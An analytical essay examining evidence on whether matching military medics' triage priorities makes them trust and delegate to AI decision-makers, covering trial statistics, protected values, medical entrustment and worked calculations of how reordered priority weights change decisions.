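This time, participants were more willing to trust and delegate to decision-makers who matched them on lives saved. For quality of life, the relationship was weak or inconsistent. The alignment scores also covered a wider range than before, which by itself makes a correlation easier to detect. Because the team changed several things at once, we can't tell which change mattered.

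### What the recalculation does to the evidence

Once Cohn and colleagues had calibrated the probes and recalculated the scores, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

There is a good statistical reason why better measurement could have this effect. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, by a predictable amount:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{rating}}}$$

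Each $R$ is the reliability of a measure, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Suppose the true correlation between alignment and trust is .30 and the trust ratings have a reliability of .8. If the alignment score has a reliability of only .2, the researchers will observe a correlation of about .12. If calibration raises its reliability to .7, they will observe about .22. With 200 independent ratings, a correlation of .22 would easily pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, but .12 would not reach it.

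The calibration also used the reference population's choices rather than the trust ratings, so Cohn and colleagues weren't adjusting the scores to fit the participants' trust.

However, researchers disappointed by a result can usually think of several reasonable ways to rescore the data. If an attribute has no effect at all, each new method has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. With five unrelated methods, the chance that at least one does is 23% ($1 - 0.95^5$). Methods applied to the same answers are related, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Cohn and colleagues don't report whether they tried any other methods. They looked for a new one partly because quality of life had performed badly.

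The result for lives saved is the stronger of the two because it appeared with the original scores. The result for quality of life still needs a trial with a scoring method fixed in advance. McVay and colleagues recruited new participants but studied different attributes, so their trial can't confirm or refute the quality-of-life result.

### Results with 64 military medical staff

*A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI* (Summerville, Marti and colleagues, 2025) is a four-page conference paper published in May. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article whose title is its conclusion, followed in October. The conference paper is not independent of the other evidence, because Amy Summerville and Alice Leung, who co-wrote it, are also among the primary researchers on McVay's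 team.

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Of these, 52 were combat medics, and the rest were mostly emergency technicians, nurses and physician assistants. The results cover 64 of the 75. After measuring each participant's attributes, the team selected the AI targets that matched that person most and least closely. Participants then rated their trust in an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned AI.

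Trust rose with alignment. The correlation was .22 when the AI was tuned to one attribute (189 ratings from 63 people) and .23 when it was tuned to several (256 ratings from 64 people), and both were statistically significant. If we treat the ratings as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about .08 to .35, so the true correlation could be very small or moderate.

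Squaring the correlation of .22 gives the share of the variation in trust that alignment predicts, which is about 5%. The rest came from other sources, such as a medic's general tendency to give high or low ratings, her opinion of a particular decision, or chance. If both measures follow a normal distribution and we took two of the ratings at random, the decision-maker with the higher alignment score would also have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if alignment and trust were unrelated.

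A correlation of .22 is far too small to support Cohn and colleagues' description of alignment on these attributes as "a necessary foundation for trust". Many participants must have trusted an AI that matched them poorly, or distrusted one that matched them well.

### Why 85% chose the aligned AI

McVay and colleagues also had participants choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, and they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Even if we count each of the 64 participants only once, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 94%, well above the 50% expected from random choice.

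This looks much more impressive than 5% of the variation in trust, but both results can come from the same modest preference. Suppose medics' ratings of the baseline AI have a standard deviation of one point because some medics rate more generously than others. Medics rate the aligned AI half a point higher on average. This difference has a standard deviation of half a point across medics and is unrelated to how generously they rate. If the differences are normally distributed, 84% of medics will rate the aligned AI higher and presumably choose it. Yet the correlation between which AI a medic is rating and her rating will be only about .23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ratings.

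The correlation is low because it compares ratings from different people, and a harsh medic may rate the AI she prefers lower than a generous medic rates the AI she rejects. In a forced choice, each medic compares the two AIs herself, so how generously she rates in general doesn't affect the result. A forced choice also doesn't measure the size of the preference, so the aligned AI would have won 100% of the choices even if every medic had found it only very slightly better.

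McVay and colleagues report that each one-unit increase in alignment was associated with 2.75 times the odds of choosing the aligned AI (an odds ratio of 2.75). For a medic equally likely to choose either AI, a one-unit increase would raise the probability of choosing the aligned one from 50% to about 73%. The size of this effect depends on the unit, which the team doesn't specify. One unit would be the entire scale if alignment runs from 0 to 1, but only an ordinary difference between two decision-makers if the team standardised the scores.

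In a forced choice, medics also can't keep the decision for themselves, so those who trust neither AI must still choose one. Park and colleagues did let people reject every AI adviser, and people often did so when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Kitware describes the programme's second-phase goal in two ways. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the goal is to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60% to 85%, and McVay's result matches that figure. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), it is to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. The forced choices provide no evidence that the delegation goal was met, because medics who prefer one AI to another may not want to delegate to either.

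### Similarity or good decisions?

Medics may have trusted the aligned AI because it resembled them or because they thought it made good decisions. These explanations are hard to separate if most medics have similar priorities. Suppose 80 of 100 medics give high priority to saving the most lives and 20 give it low priority. All 100 see one AI that gives it high priority and one that gives it low priority, and all 100 trust the first. Then 80 medics trust the AI that matches them, and 20 trust the one that doesn't.

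The medic trusts the AI in 80 of the 100 pairings where they match, and in only 20 of the 100 where they don't. Alignment appears to predict trust very well, although none of the medics in the example care whether the AI resembles them.

To rule this out, researchers could compare medics who score high on an attribute with medics who score low. If resemblance matters, medics who give low priority to saving the most lives should put more trust in the AI that does the same. Neither Cohn and colleagues nor McVay and colleagues report such a comparison. McVay and colleagues chose a separate target for each participant, but this helps only if participants differed enough to get different targets.

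The correlations also can't tell us whether a close match raises trust or a poor match lowers it. The ratings include an AI chosen to match the participant as little as possible, and that AI may account for much of the effect. The forced choices are better evidence on this question because they excluded the misaligned AI, and participants still chose the aligned one by a wide margin.

The medics mostly saw decisions without reasons, so they could judge only what the AI did. The trials therefore test a match on attributes as it appears in decisions, not cognitive alignment itself. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues added explanations in a pilot study with civilians.

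### Why the trials don't give a minimum

None of the trials estimates how closely an AI must match a medic before she will delegate to it. McVay and colleagues picked the most and least aligned targets to make the difference as large as possible. That is a sensible way to test whether alignment has any effect, but it provides little information about intermediate levels of alignment.

Trust might rise steadily as the match improves, or it might stay low until the match reaches a certain level, then jump and stay high. Both patterns produce low trust at one end and high trust at the other, so a straight line fitted to the data will slope upwards in either case. The baseline AI adds some scores in the middle, but where they fall depends on how closely an untuned model happens to match each participant.

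Researchers could test whether medics require a minimum level of alignment before they delegate. They could show each medic AIs at several levels of alignment, in random order, and ask each time whether she would delegate the decision or make it herself. The minimum could differ between attributes, and an average across them would hide this. For example, a medic may tolerate a large difference on whether to search for more casualties but almost none on whether to favour her own unit.

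All of these trials also used simulated patients. The attribute measures predicted what participants did in the open-ended virtual-reality exercise, so they capture more than how people answer written questions. But that exercise tested the medics' own triage, and didn't require them to hand real patients over to an AI and live with the results.

### The British trials

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, reports that researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, using simulated mass-casualty incidents. An AI then played a lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with the participant. Participants reviewed the lead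 medic's responses and decided whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and the number of lives saved. They could therefore provide the new quality-of-life data that Cohn and colleagues need, and would show whether the American results hold for medics with different training. But Dstl's description doesn't mention a baseline AI, and without one it would be hard to tell whether participants were drawn to the aligned medic or put off by the misaligned one.

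Dstl described the trials but announced no results. It said the analysis would inform its research on how people and AI work together, and it hoped that greater confidence in delegating would let medics triage and treat larger groups faster. The trials as described measure willingness to delegate, so a separate study would have to test whether delegation saves time or lives.

### From triage to cyber defence

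DARPA originally planned to move from small-unit triage to mass-casualty triage in the second phase. According to Kitware, that phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity. The goal is to let people delegate decisions to an AI without supervising each one.

Security staff also face trade-offs between keeping data confidential, keeping it intact and keeping systems available. If an intruder gets into a hospital's network, disconnecting the server protects patients' records but prevents doctors from reading them. Competent administrators could disagree about whether to disconnect it, much as medics might disagree about whom to treat first.

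Cybersecurity would be a good test of whether the effect of alignment extends beyond triage, and one of DARPA's stated goals is a theory that predicts delegation across domains. The attributes would have to change, since merit and affiliation have no obvious equivalent in a decision about a server. Cybersecurity may provide more feedback than triage does. An administrator can often find out later whether an intruder copied records, and might then judge the AI by its results and care less about whether it decides as she would.

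In January 2026, Kitware described AI agents that it was developing and testing in simulated networks, but reported no trial in which security staff rated them or delegated to them. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence only as a possible direction for future research.

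## Which differences do medics accept in a colleague they delegate to?

Medics already hand patients over to one another, knowing that not all colleagues make the same decisions. The differences they accept in a colleague are a natural first guess at those they would accept in an AI.

The most relevant research is a short conference paper, *A Framework for Identifying Key Decision-Maker Attributes in Uncertain and Complex Environments* (Borders, Leung and Condon, 2025). Keswani and colleagues summarise two of its findings. Medics said they would delegate triage decisions to colleagues who tolerated more or less personal risk than they did, as long as those colleagues stayed within an acceptable professional range. But medics who ignore group membership in their own triage were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who said he gave priority to patients from his own group.

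This account is second-hand, and Keswani and colleagues don't mention how many medics took part, what the researchers asked them or how many refused. The findings may come from interviews. Seawaves reported that the Raytheon BBN team, which Leung led in DARPA's programme, planned to interview medical professionals and first responders about how they make hard trade-offs, and then test whether a match in attributes between two people affects their willingness to delegate. If the medics gave these answers in interviews, they were predicting their own behaviour, and they might be less choosy with a real colleague and casualties to treat.

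### A range set by the profession

Keswani and colleagues treat the first finding as an example of a soft constraint and the second as an example of a hard one. But the first doesn't quite fit the idea that people want a delegate who resembles them. Suppose researchers score medics from 0 to 100 on how much they prioritize their own safety, and the profession considers anything from 20 to 70 reasonable. A medic who scores 30 would delegate to a colleague at 65, 35 points away, but refuse one at 10, only 20 points away. An alignment score that measured distance from her own position would rank the colleague she refuses above the one she accepts.

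The finding about group membership may work the same way, with a much narrower range. *Battlefield Triage A Resolvable Moral Tragedy* discusses whether a doctor may use nationality to break a tie between wounded soldiers. Outside the military, according to the article, doctors clearly may not, because they learn early to ignore race, ethnicity, religion, social status and nationality in triage. A medic might therefore refuse to delegate to a colleague who favours his own group because he breaks a professional rule, not because he differs from her.

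To tell these explanations apart, we would need answers from medics who do favour their own unit, but Keswani and colleagues report none. Similarly, the AI trials would have needed to compare medics with high and low scores.

Written codes don't fully explain where medics are flexible either. The American Medical Association's code, quoted in the same article, places patients' welfare above physicians' self-interest and obligations to other groups. Taken literally, that would rule out a medic's concern for her own safety as firmly as it rules out favouritism. Medics may accept concern for safety more readily because some caution also helps patients, since a medic who gets shot can't treat anyone. Favouring one's own unit usually just changes which patients get help.

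Commanders also limit the treatment choices doctors can make. In interviews for *Ethical challenges faced by French military doctors deployed in the Sahel*, three doctors with combat units said they had received orders not to treat injured or sick people because the area wasn't secure. Another doctor wanted to keep a confused, feverish civilian on the base and put him on a drip, but was ordered not to keep the man, who had supposedly broken in. The doctor gave him oral treatment instead, even though the man was vomiting.

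Someone who saw only that last decision could easily conclude that the doctor cared less about civilians than about soldiers, but he explained it quite differently. A colleague deciding whether to delegate to him would need to know why he sent the patient away, because she might accept security as a reason but not nationality. A hard constraint can therefore apply to the reason for a decision even when the decision itself is acceptable.

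Some medics also work under rules that favour their own group. *The role of tactical police medics in the prehospital environment* describes a rule that reserves advanced procedures for fellow officers. Some of the medics found it hard not to help civilians, especially when the police operation might have caused the injuries. Many said they would invoke the legal doctrine of necessity and treat civilians if they had to, although this could lose them their managers' trust or even their medical role. These medics hadn't left their jobs over the rule, so a person may tolerate an official rule that favours their own group while objecting to it in principle. This doesn't show whether they would choose to delegate to a colleague who agreed with the rule.

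### Values that people refuse to trade off

Psychologists have studied this kind of refusal outside medicine. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) gave that name to values that people say they won't trade off against anything else, however large the benefit. For example, someone may insist that no economic gain could justify destroying an ancient forest.

Baron and Spranca proposed that people who hold a protected value tend to think the duty behind it applies to everyone, even those who don't recognise it. This would explain why medics treat the two attributes differently. A medic who is comfortable with danger needn't think that all her colleagues should be, but if she thinks it is wrong to favour one's own group, she will think it is wrong for them too.

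People also care about their own part in violating a protected value, not only about the harm that results. A medic who knowingly hands casualties to a biased colleague may feel complicit in his bias, even if he treats everyone in the order she would have chosen.

Third, the size of the violation matters less than one would expect. This is a problem for alignment scores, which depend on size. Suppose a medic never favours her own unit and an AI does so in 5% of cases. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is only about 0.025. Subtracting that from 1 gives the AI an alignment score of about 0.97, but the medic might still refuse to delegate to it at all.

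Cohn and colleagues included an attribute they called "sacred values" in their small internal trial, but they don't report whether participants refused any decision-maker because of it.

In one experiment in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They thought badly of him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less of him if he saved the child after long deliberation than if he did so at once. But when he had to choose which of two sick children to save, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

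Tetlock and colleagues call the choice between a child and money a taboo trade-off, because it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one. They call the choice between two children a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. Most triage is tragic in this sense, and a medic would expect a colleague to think carefully about whose life to save. But she might be alarmed to learn that he had considered the casualties' units, even if he treated them in the right order. Decision alignment doesn't capture the reasoning she would be reacting to.

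The same distinction might explain why medics disagree about favouring their own unit. A medic who regards loyalty to his comrades as sacred may see a choice between a comrade and a stranger as tragic, while a colleague who doesn't may see it as taboo.

Hard constraints may be less absolute than people claim. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) found that people often accepted trade-offs they had ruled out when the harm was small or unlikely enough compared with the benefit. Keswani and colleagues say hard constraints cover "categorically unacceptable" reasoning, but the medics they cite were only "often" unwilling to delegate, so presumably some would have delegated, at least in some circumstances. A medic who rejects a biased colleague when another is available might accept him if half the casualties would otherwise go untreated.

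### How supervisors decide what to entrust to trainees

Researchers in medical education have studied how supervising doctors decide what to delegate. In *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training* (2005), Olle ten Cate introduced the entrustable professional activity, a unit of work that a supervisor hands over once a trainee has shown the competence to do it. In later work, ten Cate and others distinguish five levels of supervision. The trainee first only observes, then acts with the supervisor present, then with the supervisor on call, then alone, and finally supervises others. A supervisor may let the same trainee stitch a wound alone but insist on being in the room when he inserts a chest drain.

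*Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008) found that before supervisors allowed trainees more independence, they considered not only knowledge and skill but also whether trainees recognised their own limits, told the truth and were conscientious. *The Ingredients of a Rich Entrustment Decision* (Ten Cate and Chen, 2020) lists similar qualities: capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency, which roughly means taking initiative.

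Neither list includes similarity to the supervisor. A cautious supervisor can entrust a task to a bolder trainee if she is confident that he will call her when he can't handle something. If the same is true of AI, medics might accept larger differences in priorities from a system that reliably recognises cases it can't handle and hands them back.

But perhaps supervisors don't ask about similarity because they can take much of it for granted. The trainee has had much the same education as they had and follows the same guidelines. He is also unlikely to make many decisions on which competent doctors disagree, at least at first, and the supervisor can correct those he does make. Integrity also covers some hard constraints, so a trainee who chose patients by nationality would fail on it, however skilled he was.

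Experienced doctors who delegate triage itself are a closer comparison. During the Covid-19 pandemic, some proposed that intensive-care doctors should leave admission decisions to a separate triage team. *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* mentions the suggestion that people their peers recognise as leaders should run these teams, and recommends choosing intensive-care specialists with a reputation for ethical sensitivity. Neither criterion requires the leader to share the priorities of the doctors who give up the decision.

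According to the article, this arrangement can also hurt the doctors it is meant to protect, because others may blame them for stopping treatment, a decision they didn't share. So even a competent and respected delegate may make decisions that the people who delegated find hard to accept, and a closer match between them might help.

Participants in triage simulations in Washington State valued clinical experience, especially in critical care, because they thought it helped team members recognise patterns with little information, make decisions under uncertainty and accept the moral burden of the task. *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* also emphasises how members think and how they deliberate together. Although their task was to allocate scarce resources across the population, participants were reluctant to disregard individual patients entirely.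 A delegate without this reluctance might follow the allocation rules more consistently, but some participants might not have wanted that person on the team.

### Does the tolerance carry over to an AI?

Keswani and colleagues suggest that medics might tolerate AI systems that give different priority to medics' safety, as they do colleagues who differ in this way. Their caution is justified, because a medic who accepts a bolder colleague knows a lot about him besides his attitude to risk. He has had similar training, answers to the same commanders, and could lose his post for recklessness. She has probably worked with many medics like him and has a good idea of how far he would go. She has no comparable experience of a new AI, and can't assume that a system that scores as moderate on her test cases will be moderate elsewhere. Developers could build in limits and test them, but she would have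 to trust the developers.

Tolerance of personal risk also means something different when an AI makes the decisions. A bold medic puts himself in danger, but if an AI sends a medic across open ground to reach a casualty, she takes the risk. She might accept a much bolder colleague and still want an AI to be about as cautious as she is. A human team leader can also send other people into danger, but he often shares some of it.

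People might forgive a medic who, out of loyalty, favours friends he has served with for years. Medics may find it harder to excuse an AI that favours a unit, because it has no comrades and any such preference comes from the way people trained or instructed it. But medics who worry about a colleague's private loyalties might be relieved to delegate to a system that has none.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting findings on whether people prefer to delegate decisions to humans or to AI. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because machines seem to lack agency and emotional experience. Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more likely to delegate to an AI than to a person, because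 they thought an AI had fewer intentions of its own and so was less likely to act in its own interest. Both studies compare humans with AI in general, so neither shows whether people accept a smaller difference in priorities from an AI than from a colleague.

Separate trust results for each attribute would help, but the trials with medics report few. Cohn and colleagues give separate results for the number of lives saved and for quality of life, but the finding by Borders and colleagues concerns other attributes. The result for quality of life was initially weaker, but this may only reflect poor measurement, so it doesn't show that medics tolerate more disagreement about quality of life.

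McVay and colleagues tested personal safety and affiliation with one's own unit, but they combined all four attributes when they reported how alignment related to trust. Separate correlations might have been too imprecise to tell us much. If the 189 single-attribute ratings were spread evenly over the four attributes, each would have about 47. With 47 independent ratings, a correlation of .22 has a 95% confidence interval from about −.07 to .48. The correlations for personal safety and affiliation would have to differ by roughly .4 before we could be reasonably confident that the difference was real.

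A better test would use medics who ignore group membership. Each would see two decision-makers who differ from them by the same amount, one on personal safety and the other on loyalty to a unit. If the distinction between soft and hard constraints is right, many more medics should refuse to delegate to the one who differs on loyalty. Researchers could tell half the medics that the decision-makers were colleagues and the other half that they were AI systems, and see whether this difference held in both groups.

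## How far can an AI's order of priorities differ before its decisions do?

Keswani and colleagues conjecture in their position paper that a user might trust an AI that ranks her top considerations in a slightly different order, as long as they remain among the most important. They think she would accept this more readily if the system had a practical or computational reason for the change. As evidence, they report that medics would delegate to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, but this concerns the strength of one consideration rather than the order of several.

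Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture directly. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) came closest. Its 89 participants rated themselves on ten basic values, such as security and achievement, then took advice from five AI agents on entering a building to save a hostage. The first agent promoted the participant's two highest-ranked values, the second promoted the third and fourth, and so on. If trust had fallen from each agent to the next, the size of the drops would have given some idea of how much difference people tolerate.

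However, participants rated the second agent as more similar to them than the first. The researchers dropped the five levels and correlated perceived similarity with trust instead. The correlation was moderate (Kendall coefficient 0.46), but it can't show how far an order of priorities may shift. The ranks may have been part of the problem, because people often gave several values the same score and the researchers broke these ties by asking them to choose. Two neighbouring ranks could therefore stand for almost no difference in importance.

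In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) varied the weights given to avoiding injury and saving time. In their simulation, a robot advises a person searching a series of sites whether to send in an armoured vehicle first, which prevents injury but takes time. When a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, trust fell sharply if 70% of sites held a threat, but much less if 30% did. The simulated person gained trust whenever the robot's advice turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by the person's own weights. A robot with different weights could therefore keep that trust as long as its advice met this standard.

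They then ran the task with 24 students, at a fairly high level of threat. The students followed about 28 of 40 recommendations from a robot with fixed weights and about 36 from one that learned and adopted their weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.42 in the first robot and 0.65 in the second. The difference is large, but the study included too few degrees of mismatch to locate a limit. The students also saw each recommendation before they chose, so trust may have produced some of the agreement. *Value-Based Large Language Model Agent Simulation for Mutual Evaluation of Trust* (2025) compares three levels of similarity and finds more trust at higher levels, but both the trusted and the trusting parties were language models.

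### A medic with four priorities

We have no direct test, but we can calculate how many decisions a new order of priorities would change. The weights below are hypothetical, and we calculated the percentages from them rather than taking them from a study.

Suppose a medic gives severity of injury a weight of 0.40, chance of survival 0.35, finishing the current treatment 0.15, and her own safety 0.10. She scores each option from 0 to 10 on each consideration and picks the option with the higher weighted total. An AI uses the same scores but swaps the first two weights.

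Casualty A scores 8 for severity and 4 for survival. Casualty B scores 5 and 7, and the two are equal on everything else. Weighing severity and survival together, the medic gives A 4.6 points and B 4.45, so she treats A. The AI gives A 4.4 and B 4.55, so it treats B. They disagree because the two casualties' totals are so close. If A's lead in severity were 4 points instead of 3, both would choose A.

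To find out how often this happens, let $x$ be the list of differences between two options on the four considerations. The medic, with weights $w$, picks the first option if $w \cdot x$ is positive. The AI, with weights $v$, does so if $v \cdot x$ is positive. If $x$ is equally likely to point in any direction, they disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between the two sets of weights divided by $\pi$:

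$$P(\text{disagree}) = \frac{\theta}{\pi}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{w \cdot v}{|w||v|}$$

*Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) uses this result in a proof about learning from examples. The result holds because the differences are equally likely to point in any direction in the plane that contains both sets of weights. The medic and the AI disagree when the differences point into either of two opposite wedges, each of angle $\theta$, which together take up $2\theta$ of the full circle's $2\pi$.

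When the AI only swaps two of her weights, $w_i$ and $w_j$, the formula becomes simpler:

$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{(w_i - w_j)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2 + w_4^2}$$

The bottom of the fraction is 0.315 for this medic whichever weights are swapped, so only the gap between the two weights matters.

| Weights swapped | Gap | Kendall's tau | Choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.05 | 0.67 | 4% |
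| Second and third | 0.20 | 0.67 | 16% |
| First and last | 0.30 | −0.67 | 25% |

Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of considerations that two rankings put in the same order, is the same for the first two swaps, although one changes four times as many decisions as the other. Swapping the last two weights also changes 4% of decisions, because they too differ by 0.05. A swap at the top of the list therefore doesn't necessarily change more decisions than one at the bottom.

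An AI can keep her priorities in exactly the same order and still disagree with her more often than an AI that changes the order. An AI with weights of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 ranks the priorities as she does, which gives a tau of 1, but it disagrees with her on 17% of choices.

This is a problem for the condition that her top considerations stay near the top. The condition works for this medic because her first two weights are close together and well above the rest, but for other medics a "slightly different order" could change many decisions. If a colleague's weights were 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, swapping his top two would change 29% of choices, while swapping his second and third would change only 3%. A third medic might decide on severity alone and use survival only to break ties. If an AI reversed those two, its choices would differ from hers half the time, assuming exact ties are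 rare.

The formula also doesn't cover people who use thresholds, as some participants in the kidney interviews did. If a medic ignores survival until it falls below some level, the effect of a new order of priorities depends on how many patients fall below that level.

### When the options are related

In real cases, the differences between options don't point in every direction equally often. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* describes the flat maximum effect, in which quite large changes to a set of weights often make little difference to how well the weighted sum predicts. The paper explains that this happens when the considerations are strongly correlated, because an option that does well on one then tends to do well on the others. If every pair of the medic's four considerations had a correlation of 0.5, and the differences followed a normal distribution, the three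 swaps would change about 2%, 8% and 12% of choices, roughly half as many as before.

In triage, severity and chance of survival may often be negatively correlated, because the most severely injured patients tend to be the least likely to survive. With a correlation of −0.5 between those two and none between the others, swapping their order of priority changes about 7% of choices instead of 4%.

The difficulty of the choice matters more. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measures how hard a choice is for a person by how close the two options score under that person's own weights. The next table applies this measure to the medic, again assuming unrelated considerations and normally distributed differences.

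| Weights swapped | All cases | Hardest quarter | Easier half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4% | 16% | 0% |
| Second and third | 16% | 39% | 3% |
| First and last | 25% | 44% | 12% |

Nearly all the disagreement from swapping the top two weights occurs in the hardest quarter of cases. In those cases, the AI with the first and last weights swapped agrees with the user only a little more often than chance.

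People are also inconsistent in hard cases. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 participants chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to remember. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair about 6% to 20% of the time. They did so more often when four facts favoured each patient than when seven favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

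If the medic is like the people in that study, even an AI that always gave her usual answer would contradict her on some days. An AI that swaps her top two priorities differs from her on 4% of all cases and 16% of the hardest, no more often than those people contradicted themselves. It seems unreasonable to ask an AI to match a user's order of priorities more closely than the user follows it. The weights the researchers estimated for each person also drifted, so models fitted to sessions further apart agreed less. But these were online participants with no responsibility for patients, and experienced medics may be more consistent.

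### What would the medic notice?

In the study by Park and colleagues, participants saw each AI adviser respond to eight dilemmas before deciding whether to use it. If the medic sees eight decisions by an AI, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of differing from hers, the probability of at least one disagreement is

$$1 - (1-p)^8$$

This comes to about 28% for the AI that swaps her top two weights, 76% for the one that swaps the second and third, and 90% for the one that swaps the first and last.

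Suppose 100 medics watch the first of these AIs and all 100 then agree to delegate to it. About 72 of them will have seen it agree with them every time, so their willingness to delegate doesn't show that they tolerate a reordered list of priorities. A medic would have to watch 74 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing a disagreement.

Her own inconsistency makes a difference in priorities even harder to detect. If she departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, she has a 57% chance of disagreeing at least once in eight decisions with an AI that uses exactly her weights, and a 68% chance with an AI that swaps the top two. One disagreement is therefore almost no evidence of which AI she is using.

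The medic will probably also care which decisions the AI gets "wrong". Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who don't know how well an AI performs rely on it more when it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. If the medic feels confident when one option is clearly ahead, swapping her top two weights causes no disagreements in those cases. Swapping the first and last causes disagreements in 12% of the easier half of cases, and she may well see these as plain mistakes.

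Eight decisions may also be too few to show whether tolerance lasts. An AI that differs from her on 4% of decisions will differ on about 40 in a thousand. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), trust declined when an AI agent repeatedly failed to respect a user's preferences, and better behaviour afterwards did not necessarily restore it. Those preferences concerned how much the agent should intervene in the user's work, so the pattern may not hold for priorities.

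A medic can test whether an AI shares her priorities by choosing cases that would reveal a difference, rather than watching whatever cases come up. *Value Alignment Verification* compares this to designing a driver's test, a short set of questions that would reveal a mismatch in any AI. It proves that such a test exists for a robot that always chooses by a weighted sum of the same features the person uses. The choice between casualties A and B above would be a good question, since an AI that swaps the medic's top two weights must choose B. Even if she didn't design questions for a particular swap, she would have about a 75% chance of catching this one with eight cases drawn from the hardest quarter of her cases.

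### Why a veto isn't a large weight

Suppose an AI keeps all four of the medic's weights and adds a fifth consideration, whether the casualty belongs to her unit, with a weight of 0.02. If unit membership is scored like the other considerations, this AI disagrees with her on about 1% of choices, compared with 4% for the AI that swaps her top two priorities. It matches her decisions more often, but a medic who ignores group membership may well refuse it and accept the AI that swaps her priorities.

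Her standard has two parts. She accepts an AI only if

$$v_{\text{unit}} = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\theta}{\pi} \le t$$

where $t$ is the share of disagreement she tolerates on her other priorities. The second part is a soft constraint, on which the AI can be nearer or further away. The first is a hard constraint and works as a veto. If the AI gives any weight to a casualty's unit, a closer match elsewhere can't make up for it.

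Some vetoes apply to actions instead. A medic may refuse to let an AI take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, whatever the benefit. Engineers can respect this most directly by removing the option before the AI scores the rest. They could instead subtract a large penalty from the option's score, and a penalty above 10 would be enough if every total lies between 0 and 10. But if the AI also adds a point for each life saved, with no upper limit, a penalty of 50 no longer guarantees the veto once the action would save 51 more lives than the alternative. Some users might want an exception at that point, since people sometimes give up refusals they called absolute when the benefit is large enough. Others would want the AI to refuse however many lives the action would save.

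Violations of a veto can also be the hardest to spot. If the AI disagrees with the user in 1% of cases, a user who reviews eight decisions has only about an 8% chance of seeing a disagreement. A better check is to take a close case, change only the casualty's unit, and see whether the AI's choice changes. Even with the weight on the unit set to zero, the AI might favour the same people by giving weight to something that tends to go with the unit, such as the language a casualty speaks.

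### An experiment to measure tolerance

Measuring how much difference people accept would require AIs whose priorities differ from each participant's by several known amounts. The researchers would first have participants make many choices, then estimate their weights and check how well these predict further choices. They would separately analyse participants whose choices don't fit a weighted sum. Repeating some cases would show how often participants change their own answers, which is the least disagreement to expect between them and any AI.

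Each participant would then meet AIs that differ from them on, say, 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of decisions. Setting the levels by disagreement rather than by rank avoids a problem Mehrotra and colleagues may have had, that a step down the ranking could mean a large change for one person and almost none for another. A pilot should still check that people perceive the levels in the intended order, possibly using the questionnaire on perceived alignment from *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which 601 people completed about scenarios such as an autonomous car and a medical care robot.

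Two of the AIs should disagree with a participant about equally often but for different reasons. For the medic above, one could keep her order but use the weights 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, which changes 17% of choices, and the other could swap her second and third priorities, which changes 16%. If she accepts the first more readily, the order matters to her beyond its effect on decisions. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that Sanneman and Shah analysed measures of alignment between people's goals and an AI's reward function and found two underlying factors, one for the features and one for the resulting behaviour. That gives some reason to think the order could matter separately from the decisions. A third AI could break one of the participant's hard constraints on only 1% of decisions.

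To distinguish tolerating disagreement from not noticing it, the experiment would show half the participants only the AI's decisions. The other half would also read the AI's priorities and how often it would disagree with them. If both groups delegate equally often to an AI that disagrees with them on 5% of decisions, people probably do tolerate that much. If the informed group delegates less, some of the first group's apparent tolerance was a failure to notice the disagreement. The informed group needs the rate of disagreement as well as the ranking, because "survival before severity" may sound like a serious difference even when it changes one decision in 25.

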